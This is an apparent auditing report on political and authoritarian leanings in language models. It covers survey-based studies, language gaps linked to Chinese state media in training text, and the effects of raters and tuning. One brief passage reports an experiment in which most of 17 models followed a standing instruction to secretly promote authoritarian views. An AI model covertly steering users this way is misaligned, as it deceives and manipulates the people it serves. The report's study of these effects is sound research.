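Closed answers may predict poorly because they depend on wording. One six-statement questionnaire measures submission with two statements, one praising young people who defy authority and the other calling for discipline and unity behind the country's leaders. Respondents who agree more with one should agree less with the other, but judging by the reliability figures, models that agreed more with one tended to agree more with both. Differences between models on this pair therefore seem to reflect a general tendency to agree with statements more than any attitude toward leaders. Other questionnaires, including a 40-statement dogmatism scale, were much more internally consistent. Reversing the order of the options barely changed the average scores.

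### One model at four stages of training

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, release versions from different stages of training, so Einwiller and colleagues could compare a small base model with three tuned versions of it. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of authoritarian answers in the closed format, and the last covers open answers to all 15 questionnaires.

| Version | Aggression | Submission | Conventionalism | Open answers |
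|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 37.4 | 42.5 | 24.8 |
| After training on example answers | 60.0 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 42.9 |
| After training on preferences | 50.5 | 30.2 | 58.2 | 34.3 |
| Final version, after practice on tasks with checkable answers | 59.7 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 30.6 |

All three tuned versions chose authoritarian answers to closed questions more often than the base model, on average across the 15 questionnaires. But the table shows no increase in submission, so the higher average isn't evidence that tuning made the model more deferential. The base model's rates were also fairly close to the 45.2% expected from random choice, which fits the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that base models spread their answers almost evenly. Tuning may have made the model's answers more definite without shifting any lean it had before.

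In realistic texts, Olmo's base model already produced authoritarian content at a low rate, comparable to that of other companies' tuned models. Tuning lowered the rate somewhat, and the three tuned versions differed little. Safety tuning therefore can't be the main reason for the low rate in Olmo's realistic writing. But Olmo is only one small model, and a large commercial system with detailed behaviour rules might develop differently.

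### Country of origin

Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik questioned six models, each in the main language of its country of origin, and concluded that models' answers reflect the political culture of their home country. Einwiller and colleagues asked everything in English and found that origin doesn't predict authoritarian answers. On the closed submission statements, their two Chinese models averaged 14.5% and the six finished American ones 22%.

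The better evidence that a model's answers are linked to its country of origin comes from the ten-statement authoritarianism scale that Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik used. With scores converted back to the original format, where 1 is the least authoritarian answer and 9 the most, the Polish model PLLuM averaged 1.0, France's Le Chat 1.2 and GPT-4o 1.6. DeepSeek and Russia's GigaChat averaged 2.6, and JAIS, from the United Arab Emirates, 3.8. The three models from democracies had the three lowest scores, which would happen by chance one time in 20. All six averages were on the non-authoritarian side of the midpoint.

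The paper's main measure is a 0 to 100 index that combines this scale with a scale of support for social hierarchy, World Values Survey questions on systems of government, and Pew questions on the importance of nine democratic principles. In the table, higher scores are more democratic.

| Model | Authoritarianism | Hierarchy | Systems of government | Pew principles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
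| PLLuM | 80 | 96 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Le Chat | 78 | 96 | 12 | 90 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 94 | 14 | 90 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 94 | 12 | 89 | 33.0 |
| GigaChat | 64 | 85 | 9.5 | 90 | 19.8 |
| JAIS | 52 | 92 | 14 | 89 | 0 |

JAIS gets 0 even though it ties with GPT-4o for the most democratic answers to the questions about systems of government, which deal most directly with strong leaders. PLLuM gets 100 although it ranks second to last on those questions.

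The cause is principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Standardising the four scales and repeating the calculation reproduces all six index values almost exactly, and shows how much each scale contributes. The questions on systems of government have practically no effect on the index. The Pew questions have a large effect, even though every model scored 89 or 90 out of 90, because standardising magnifies that one-point difference. With the weights held fixed, the extra point adds about 26 points to the index, so DeepSeek would rise from 33 to about 59 if it had scored 90. The weights come from only six models, so adding a seventh could change the whole ranking.

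The comparison with public opinion is also loose, because Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik use different surveys for different countries. For France they cite the 12% who approve of a strong leader without elections, and for the Emirates a poll in which 87% of young people in the Gulf put stability ahead of democracy. PLLuM's answers match the majority view in Poland but don't reflect the country's divisions. It rejected every authoritarian statement as strongly as the format allowed, while about 15% of Poles think an unchecked leader could be good.

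### Language

Each of the six models answered in only one language, so the scores can't separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the language. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to eight models in both English and Mandarin. Five were American, two Chinese and one European.

The first test was the F-scale, a 1950 predecessor of Altemeyer's scale. It has 30 statements, rated here from 1 to 6. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03, while people in the 1950s averaged about 3.84. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86. The difference between languages was statistically significant for four of the eight models. The human average is about seventy years old, so it is a poor guide to how far the models are from people today.

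These low averages can be consistent with the frequent agreement in AuAu because the two studies score answers differently. For example, a model that strongly rejects 20 of the 30 statements and slightly agrees with the other ten has an average of 2.0, far below the midpoint of 3.5. Under AuAu's method, a third of its answers would still count as authoritarian.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. They adapted the questions from surveys on leaders' policies, character and general approval. The scores are averages across the models and run from −1 for unfavourable to +1 for favourable.

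| Leaders | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Democratic | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Models rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian leaders in both English and Mandarin. In Mandarin, all eight rated authoritarian leaders more favourably than in English, and six also rated democratic leaders more favourably. The change was therefore partly a rise in ratings for leaders in general, although the gap between the two groups narrowed in six models. A tendency to choose favourable answers more often in Mandarin could explain some of this. Claude and Grok often refused to answer, which makes their scores less reliable.

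When asked in English, DeepSeek and Qwen rated authoritarian leaders within the range of the American models. The language of the question seems to matter more here than the model's origin, possibly because of state-controlled text in Chinese. Language might also explain why DeepSeek appears relatively authoritarian in the study by Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik but not in AuAu, though the two studies used different versions of the model.

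A less political question produced a similar difference. Asked to name role models for 222 nationalities, the models named authoritarian political figures 14% of the time in English and 19% in Mandarin. They may have treated "role model" as meaning a famous leader. Adding a definition that stressed good conduct reduced the share, but not to zero.

### Democracy in principle and institutions in practice

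A model's answers can strongly support a free press and still underestimate how free journalists are. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) had six models rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with the World Press Freedom Index, in which experts score countries on a 100-point scale.

On average, all six models rated countries lower than experts did, by about 6 points for DeepSeek, 12 for Mistral and 16 to 17 for the others. DeepSeek underrated 71% of countries, and the other five underrated well over 80%. A general tendency to favour institutions should have made the ratings too high. Because the comparison is with experts, it doesn't show whether the models' ratings are more negative than the public's views.

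The models underrated the freest countries most. For every ten extra points the experts gave a country, the models' shortfall grew by about 2.5 points. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that free media publish more criticism of their own conditions, while censorship hides such problems elsewhere. But the same pattern would appear if the models spread their ratings less widely than the experts did. Such variance compression could explain why the shortfall grows, but not why the ratings are too low overall.

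There is also some evidence that models favour their home countries. Every model except Mistral clearly rated press freedom in its home country higher than its general pattern of ratings would predict. This raised the United States' score by about 8 points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini, too little to offset their average shortfall against expert ratings. DeepSeek, however, rated China almost 20 points higher than the experts did, while rating most other countries too low.

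Most Greeks support democracy but doubt their existing institutions, and these views are compatible. People who expect honest elections and independent courts may judge real officials harshly because of those standards. Authoritarianism scales even score some distrust as non-authoritarian, such as rejecting the statement that people in authority "generally tell the truth."

A low submission score is therefore no evidence that a model trusts institutions, and may even suggest that it distrusts them. Similarly, a model that gives fair elections the highest importance rating may or may not think a particular country's elections are fair. Neither AuAu nor the study of world leaders measures a model's confidence in named courts, parliaments or police forces. An auditor who suspects that a model trusts these bodies too much has to ask it about them directly.

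## Tracing the error to the training text

When a model overstates how much people trust their courts, the error may come from its training text. That text represents the public unevenly because some people write far more than others, governments publish a great deal, and developers discard most web pages before training begins. But the model's answers won't necessarily be skewed in the same way. A model trained on a thousand government press releases and one opinion poll could still give the poll's figure when asked for it.

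### What web text contains

Developers take most of their training text from the web, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while Spanish and German had about 6% each, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. About 1.7 billion people speak a language that accounts for less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages, according to a rough estimate in Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. When a language has so little text, a single busy publisher, such as a government, can supply much of it.

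The share of text that comes from governments is hard to measure. In Common Crawl's figures for one 2025 crawl, the group of web addresses that includes .gov and .edu made up 1.86% of the total. That group leaves out most governments outside the United States. A Chinese ministry's address, for example, ends in gov.cn and is counted under China.

The best figures on other kinds of writing come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a large model label a sample of web pages by format, then trained a small model on those labels and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also examined what two widely used quality filters keep. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Each filter kept about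 the highest-scoring 15% of the text. The table shows the percentage of the text in each format before and after filtering.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Organisations' own news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
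| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

These shares imply that FineWeb-Edu kept nearly two-thirds of the encyclopedia-style text but only about 8% of the comments.

One suggested reason that models lean pro-institutional is that officials, journalists and academics write much of the text they learn from. Before filtering, however, blogs and comments make up 31% of the text, and the four more official formats make up only 19%. The FineWeb-Edu filter changes these shares to 21% and 34%, while the DCLM-fasttext filter changes them to 38% and 16%. The explanation therefore looks plausible for a model trained on text filtered with FineWeb-Edu, but weak if the filter was DCLM-fasttext. Companies seldom disclose which filters they use.

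A page's format is also weak evidence of who wrote it. A professor may keep a blog, and people who never write online don't appear in any row of the table. The fifth of Europeans with no interest in politics presumably write very little about it, which might help explain why they are almost absent from synthetic samples, but nobody has tested this. The filtering results also don't show whether filtering affects political answers, because Wettig and colleagues tested their models only on knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

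### From skewed text to skewed answers

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political content of several open corpora with the answers of models trained on them. In the four corpora used to train base models, 4.5% to 6.2% of the sampled English documents leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifier used to label the documents missed more left-leaning than right-leaning ones in tests, so the true imbalance may be larger.

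The researchers then scored the documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. They subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided by the total, so 60 in favour and 40 against would give 0.2. They scored the models on the same issues, using the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, and the correlation was already strong in most base models.

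Ceron and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the documents caused the answers. Each correlation is based on eight issues. The four corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own.

The issue closest to authority is "law and order", which covers policing, criminal justice, public safety and surveillance. Supporting and opposing documents were nearly balanced in all four corpora, and most models showed no strong preference. The document classifier was least accurate on this issue, so its errors may have hidden a modest lean. Still, these results provide no evidence that English web text makes models more deferential to authority.

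### State-written news in Chinese web text

Stronger evidence that training text affects answers about institutions comes from research on Chinese state media. Regulators and researchers had spent a year warning about censorship in Chinese models such as DeepSeek (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Fortune*). *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) examines whether Chinese state media also affects American models, whose developers the Chinese government doesn't control. It reports six studies, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

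The researchers began by looking for state media in training text. Chinese newspapers often print articles that follow a script from the central government, and the researchers had collected 530,694 of these in earlier work. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media".

The team searched for this wording in CulturaX, an open dataset built from Common Crawl that has about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared the five-word sequences in each pair of texts, scored the overlap from 0 to 1, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

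About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The share was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. Chinese training text about the Communist Party is thus much more likely to repeat state wording than Chinese training text in general.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place. A matching page doesn't necessarily support the government, since a critic's article that quotes a long official statement could also match.

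Chinese government websites supplied 41 times as many CulturaX documents as Chinese Wikipedia. Pages that shared wording with state-coordinated media, whatever site they appeared on, outnumbered pages that shared wording with Wikipedia by 12 to 1. Both ratios may overstate the difference in commercial training data, because developers often add Wikipedia separately.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of state media in the models. They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it could supply the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed these phrases at least as often as phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages.

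A model is unlikely to finish so many 20-word phrases by chance, so the wording was probably in these models' training text. But the completion rate doesn't measure how much of that text is state media, because the team chose the phrases a model would be most likely to memorise. A model that recites a slogan also won't necessarily praise the government when a user asks about it.

### Adding state media to a model

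To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model Meta released in 2023. They chose it because it had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on state-controlled but unscripted news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. They trained a third on other Chinese documents from CulturaX. The team saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same English training in how to answer questions.

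GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had not been trained on the Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the documents had made no difference.

The team also asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China "a democratic country".

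This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. Ordinary Chinese web text may have had an effect because it also contains state wording that the matching did not detect, or because people tend to write favourably about their own country. A model that had barely learned Chinese might also have changed its answers because its Chinese improved.

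The experiment shows that state media can change a model's output, but it probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that models are more strongly influenced by what they learn last, and here the state articles came after all the other documents. Every added document was also a scripted article, while only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matches state-coordinated media. A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one old model, but doesn't fix either problem.

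The experiment also didn't test what happens when critical text is missing, even though governments censor criticism as well as publish praise.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The scripted articles changed answers most in Chinese, followed by languages whose writing overlaps with Chinese, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages.

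Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. The team translated each answer into the other language and showed each pair entirely in Chinese or entirely in English, chosen at random, so any dislike of translated prose should have affected both sets of answers about equally.

On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. A generally warmer tone in Chinese therefore can't explain the result. By contrast, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models rate world leaders, most models' ratings of democratic leaders were also more favourable in Mandarin.

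The team extended the test to four models and used other models as judges. The table shows how often the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

The judges' result for GPT-3.5 is close to the human result, although the questions weren't identical. Correcting the judges' errors with human labels also made little difference to the results. Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

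The gap also appeared with questions people had actually asked. The team took 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. This matters not only for people seeking information but also for those using models to write, since half the political requests in a sample from the ChatGPT collection asked for help writing things such as school essays.

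Because these comparisons changed only the language of each question, they show that asking in Chinese makes the answers more favourable to the Chinese government. The role of training text is still an inference. Companies might tune their models differently in the two languages, or Chinese writers outside state media might be more positive about China than English-language writers are. The training experiment makes state media a more likely explanation, but can't show how much of the gap state media accounts for.

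### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control causes the gap, the gap should appear in other countries too. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Denmark. This excluded languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which many governments influence the available text. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English.

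The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to the government than the English one. For countries with the freest press, the two Claude models' answers were no more favourable in one language than in the other, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the local language.

This study is correlational, because nobody can assign press freedom to countries at random. Countries with less free media may have less text online, which could make a model's local-language answers vaguer and more polite. To check for this, the researchers asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern didn't recur, so it seems specific to a country's own government. Results were also similar when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except in one of the four models.

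These checks don't rule out the possibility that people in some countries with little press freedom sincerely think better of their government than foreigners do. Local text would reflect that even without state interference, so a favourable answer in Vietnamese may be as close to Vietnamese opinion as a critical one in English, or closer. Finding out which is closer requires data from people, with all the problems of running surveys under authoritarian rule.

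### What changed in newer models

The models in the *Nature* article were out of date when it appeared, so the team repeated several of the studies on newer ones. The project's *Model Audit* page covers nine models from five companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* found the same relationship with press freedom as before.

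The phrase test also gave higher figures for newer models. According to *Memorization Evidence*, bigger models are known to memorise more, but the procedure also changed. Newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and a response counted as a match if the missing words appeared anywhere in it. Longer responses have more chances to match, so part of the increase may come from the change in procedure.

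Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a bias that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers were already strongly pro-government, which left little room for its Chinese answers to be more favourable to China. The Chinese answer was more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, so the model looks relatively balanced by this measure.

To catch such cases, the team's *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players from the results of their games. Each of the 18 combinations of model and language gets a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of about 40 to 1 against an average entry, which means it would win around 98% of comparisons. Deliberate censorship may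 contribute to a result like this, so the auditor shouldn't attribute all of it to web text.

The *Nature* study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and they usually lost. The replication instead drops a question if the model refused it in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If models mainly refuse the questions on which their two answers would differ most, the replication's results understate the gap between languages.

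### Why the same mechanism can push in opposite directions

A free press reports wrongful convictions, corrupt ministers and failed policies, and people can add their own complaints online. Where the state controls the media, much of that criticism never appears. A model that reproduces the balance of its training text would then be too critical of institutions in some countries and too favourable in others.

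Suppose half the people in each of two countries trust the courts. In the first, which has a free press, 70% of texts about the courts are critical, because routine rulings are rarely newsworthy. In the second, censorship keeps that figure down to 10%. A model that treated the share of uncritical texts as the level of public trust would put trust at 30% in the first country, which is 20 points too low, and at 90% in the second, which is 40 points too high. An auditor who averaged the two errors would report that the model overstates trust by 10 points, which is not true of either country.

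The evidence is better for the upward error than for the downward one. English-language media also write critically about Denmark, so a model could be too negative about Danish institutions in both languages, with no gap between them. Loaiza and colleagues found that models underrate press freedom most in the freest countries. This is consistent with a downward error, although variance compression could produce the same pattern.

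A model can apparently write favourably about Chinese institutions in Chinese and still predict less trust in them than people report to pollsters. Waight and colleagues measured pro-government valence, or how favourable a text is to a country's rulers and state bodies, but didn't ask what share of Chinese people trust the government. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to forecast survey answers, it understated trust in China.

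This weakens the hypothesis of a general push towards institutions. If models absorb the tone of local media, the direction of the error should depend on the country and the language. The effect might extend beyond state media. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that official health information also shapes models' answers.

Training text could shift further towards governments' views. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers have paywalls, and some are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. The team says it has no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models through training text, but expects them to try.

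### How an auditor can test for it

An auditor can begin with the two-language test, which works on any chatbot. The language being tested should be spoken mostly in one country, or its training text will mix the influence of several governments. The questions should name particular leaders and institutions, and a second set should cover unrelated countries. The auditor asks each question in both languages, in separate conversations, and translates each answer into the other language. Judges then see both answers in one language, in random order, and pick the more favourable one. If other models do most of the judging, people should label a sample to check them.

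The main result is the difference between the two sets of questions, which for GPT-3.5 was 22.5 points (75.3 minus 52.8). The number of questions limits the precision more than the number of judges does, because several opinions on the same pair of answers aren't independent. In the newer audit, accounting for this made the standard errors about 30% larger. With 70 questions, the margin of error on the share for China could be as much as ten points either way. Halving that would take four times as many questions, or about 280.

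The auditor should report the results with and without refusals, and compare the model with others in the same language, since comparing only its own answers across two languages would miss a model that is equally favourable in both. It also makes sense to ask the model, in each language, what share of people trust the parliament or the courts, and to compare its answers with survey figures to see whether a warmer tone comes with a higher estimate of trust.

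A gap between languages is a reason to examine the training text. If the corpus is open, the auditor can search it for wording from a suspected source, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX. If the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) are open, the auditor can also train three copies of the model further, one on text from the suspected source, one on independent writing about the same topics from the same years, and one on random text in the same language. All three copies need the same amount of text and the same tuning afterwards.

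Mixing the suspected text with other documents would reduce the excessive influence of recent text. The auditor could make the suspected text 2% of the mix for one copy and 25% for another. These shares are close to the overall and highest match rates in CulturaX, respectively. If the 2% copy's answers are no different from those of the control copies, the source is probably too rare to explain much of the gap, even if training on that source alone changes a model's answers dramatically.

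Outsiders cannot do any of this further training when a company keeps its weights private. They can still measure the language gap and look for memorised phrases, but they should report the training text as a likely cause, not a proven one.

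## Tracing the error to raters and safety tuning

An error that appears only in the tuned version of a model points to the example answers, the raters or the company's behaviour rules, since training text alone can't explain it. Comparisons of base and tuned models show that tuning changes political answers a great deal, but they provide much less evidence about how it changes answers on trust.

### How a rater's choice becomes an answer

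Suppose a user asks whether it is worth complaining about a police officer. One reply explains how to file with the official complaints office. The other warns that such offices rarely rule against officers and suggests seeing a lawyer. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the first reply.

The second model, which learns to predict such choices, is called a reward model. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first reply to the second. Odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, correspond to a difference of 0.41.

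When the company trains the main model to score highly, it also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. A setting usually written β controls the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best trade-off between the score and the penalty, it multiplies the model's original odds of giving the first reply by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table assumes the model originally gave each reply half the time.

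| β | Odds of the first reply | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the view held by 40 raters in 100 almost disappears. A model that only maximised its score would always give the higher-scoring reply, however small the difference, and a weak penalty does little to prevent this. Many developers now skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of replies. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is designed to reach the same trade-off. Training usually stops before reaching it, so the figures show a tendency and don't predict what a particular chatbot will do.

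The same arithmetic would turn a 60 to 40 preference for the warning into 98% warnings. Amplification therefore favours whichever reply most raters prefer, whether or not it supports institutions. Raters who preferred the first reply needn't trust the police. They may have chosen it because it was clearer or more polite, and the model would still learn to recommend the complaints office.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested amplification with real survey questions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They chose questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then tuned three small base models on 11 sets of training examples, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

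On reworded versions of questions covered in training, every model's answers leaned further towards the larger group than the training examples did. This happened whether the researchers used example answers alone or added DPO, reinforcement learning or both. On questions the training hadn't covered, the lean followed the mix of training examples between about 30% and 70% and levelled off beyond that range. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the mix, so amplification may be weaker in current reasoning models.

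The order of training also makes it hard to tell which stage caused a lean. When a model had already learned one party's answers from examples, a balanced round of DPO left most of that lean in place. Training the model again on balanced examples removed it. So an auditor who finds a lean in a finished model can't assume that the raters shared it.

### Who the raters are

Companies publish little about their raters, but OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. About three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or South-East Asia. Such a group could easily differ from the public of any one country in its views of the police, but 19 people can't represent the much larger workforce that companies have hired since.

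Even a small difference between raters and the public could matter. Suppose the raters in the example prefer the official complaints office by 60 to 40, while a representative panel would prefer the lawyer by 55 to 45. With β at 0.1, a model trained on the raters' preferences would recommend the complaints office 98% of the time, while one trained on the panel's preferences would recommend it 12% of the time.

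PRISM, a public dataset built to show such differences, contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with information about the raters. A researcher could use it to check whether people from high-trust and low-trust countries rate the same kinds of replies differently. But raters mostly chose their own topics, so the dataset may not have enough conversations about courts, police or government for this comparison.

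### Whether ratings record preferences at all

PRISM also gives reason to doubt that ratings reflect settled views. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100.

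People have little reason to have preferences about greetings, but raters scored political content inconsistently too. One rater scored a chatbot's agreement that anyone who leads an insurrection "can't be a good person" at 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. The researchers attribute many such changes to people forming a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found a similar problem in opinion research, where many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related.

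Wording has a similar effect. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving those raters out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

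Inconsistent raters can still produce a lean. If half the raters in the police example chose at random and the rest preferred the complaints office by 70 to 30, the overall split would still be 60 to 40. The reward model would learn the same score difference as if every rater had a mild preference, and tuning could amplify it just as much. But the finding that raters are inconsistent weakens the idea that a model's answers reveal what its raters believe about institutions.

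Screening raters by background probably wouldn't reduce this inconsistency much, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it in PluriHarms. That result doesn't show whether groups differ in which replies they prefer.

### Written rules and AI judges

In one method of replacing human raters with AI, developed at Anthropic, a model compares two replies against a written principle and picks the one that fits it better. Developers then train on those choices as they would on human ones. A company can produce millions of comparisons this way, and a single sentence in the principles can influence all of them.

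OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude both call, in general terms, for balanced treatment of contested political questions. The constitution also tells Claude not to help people seize or keep power illegitimately. A model trained on such a rule should defend elections and limits on leaders more consistently than the public does, which would fit the strong support for democracy in models' own answers. But the rule doesn't explain why a model would overestimate how many Greeks trust their parliament.

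Even-handedness could have a more direct effect. A reply that gives equal space to trust and distrust overstates trust in a distrustful country and understates it in a trusting one. A preference for official sources might overstate trust more consistently, because a police force's own website is unlikely to emphasise complaints that it handled badly. An auditor could test this by comparing the same model's estimates of trust with and without a rule to prefer official sources.

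Written instructions can change a model's political output without further training. Einwiller and colleagues gave 17 models a standing instruction to promote authoritarian views secretly. Fifteen of them agreed with such views more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 Lite did not. No company's published rules resemble that instruction, so the experiment shows only how much a written rule can change a model's answers.

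AI judges and AI-written examples can also pass on unintended leanings. Liu and colleagues used models with a learned preference for one group's opinions to train smaller models. The smaller models acquired the preference even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A model trained on the output of another company's chatbot may therefore acquire some of the chatbot's political leanings, along with the effects of that company's raters and rules.

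### Base models compared with tuned ones

The best way to isolate the effect of tuning is to compare a base model with its own tuned version. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, made a less direct comparison. It put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and measured how closely their answers matched those of 60 American groups. The tuned models, unlike the base models, best matched liberal, educated and wealthy people.

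The table shows some of the scores by political ideology, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci, base | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003, tuned | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| AI21 j1-grande, base | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta, tuned | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched both liberals and conservatives less closely than the base model did, but it ended up closer to liberals because its match with them fell less. The two models also differed in more than tuning, since text-davinci-003 was built on a later base model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a base model that splits its answers almost evenly will seem close to any group whose members disagree with one another.

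Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, using matched base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They told each model to answer policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study as an American voter and placed the answers on a scale derived from real voters. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

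The base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the centre, while Llama's was between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three scored around −2.75, close to strong Democrats. Qwen moved 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The 2024 questions gave a similar result. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the partisan lean or greatly amplifies it.

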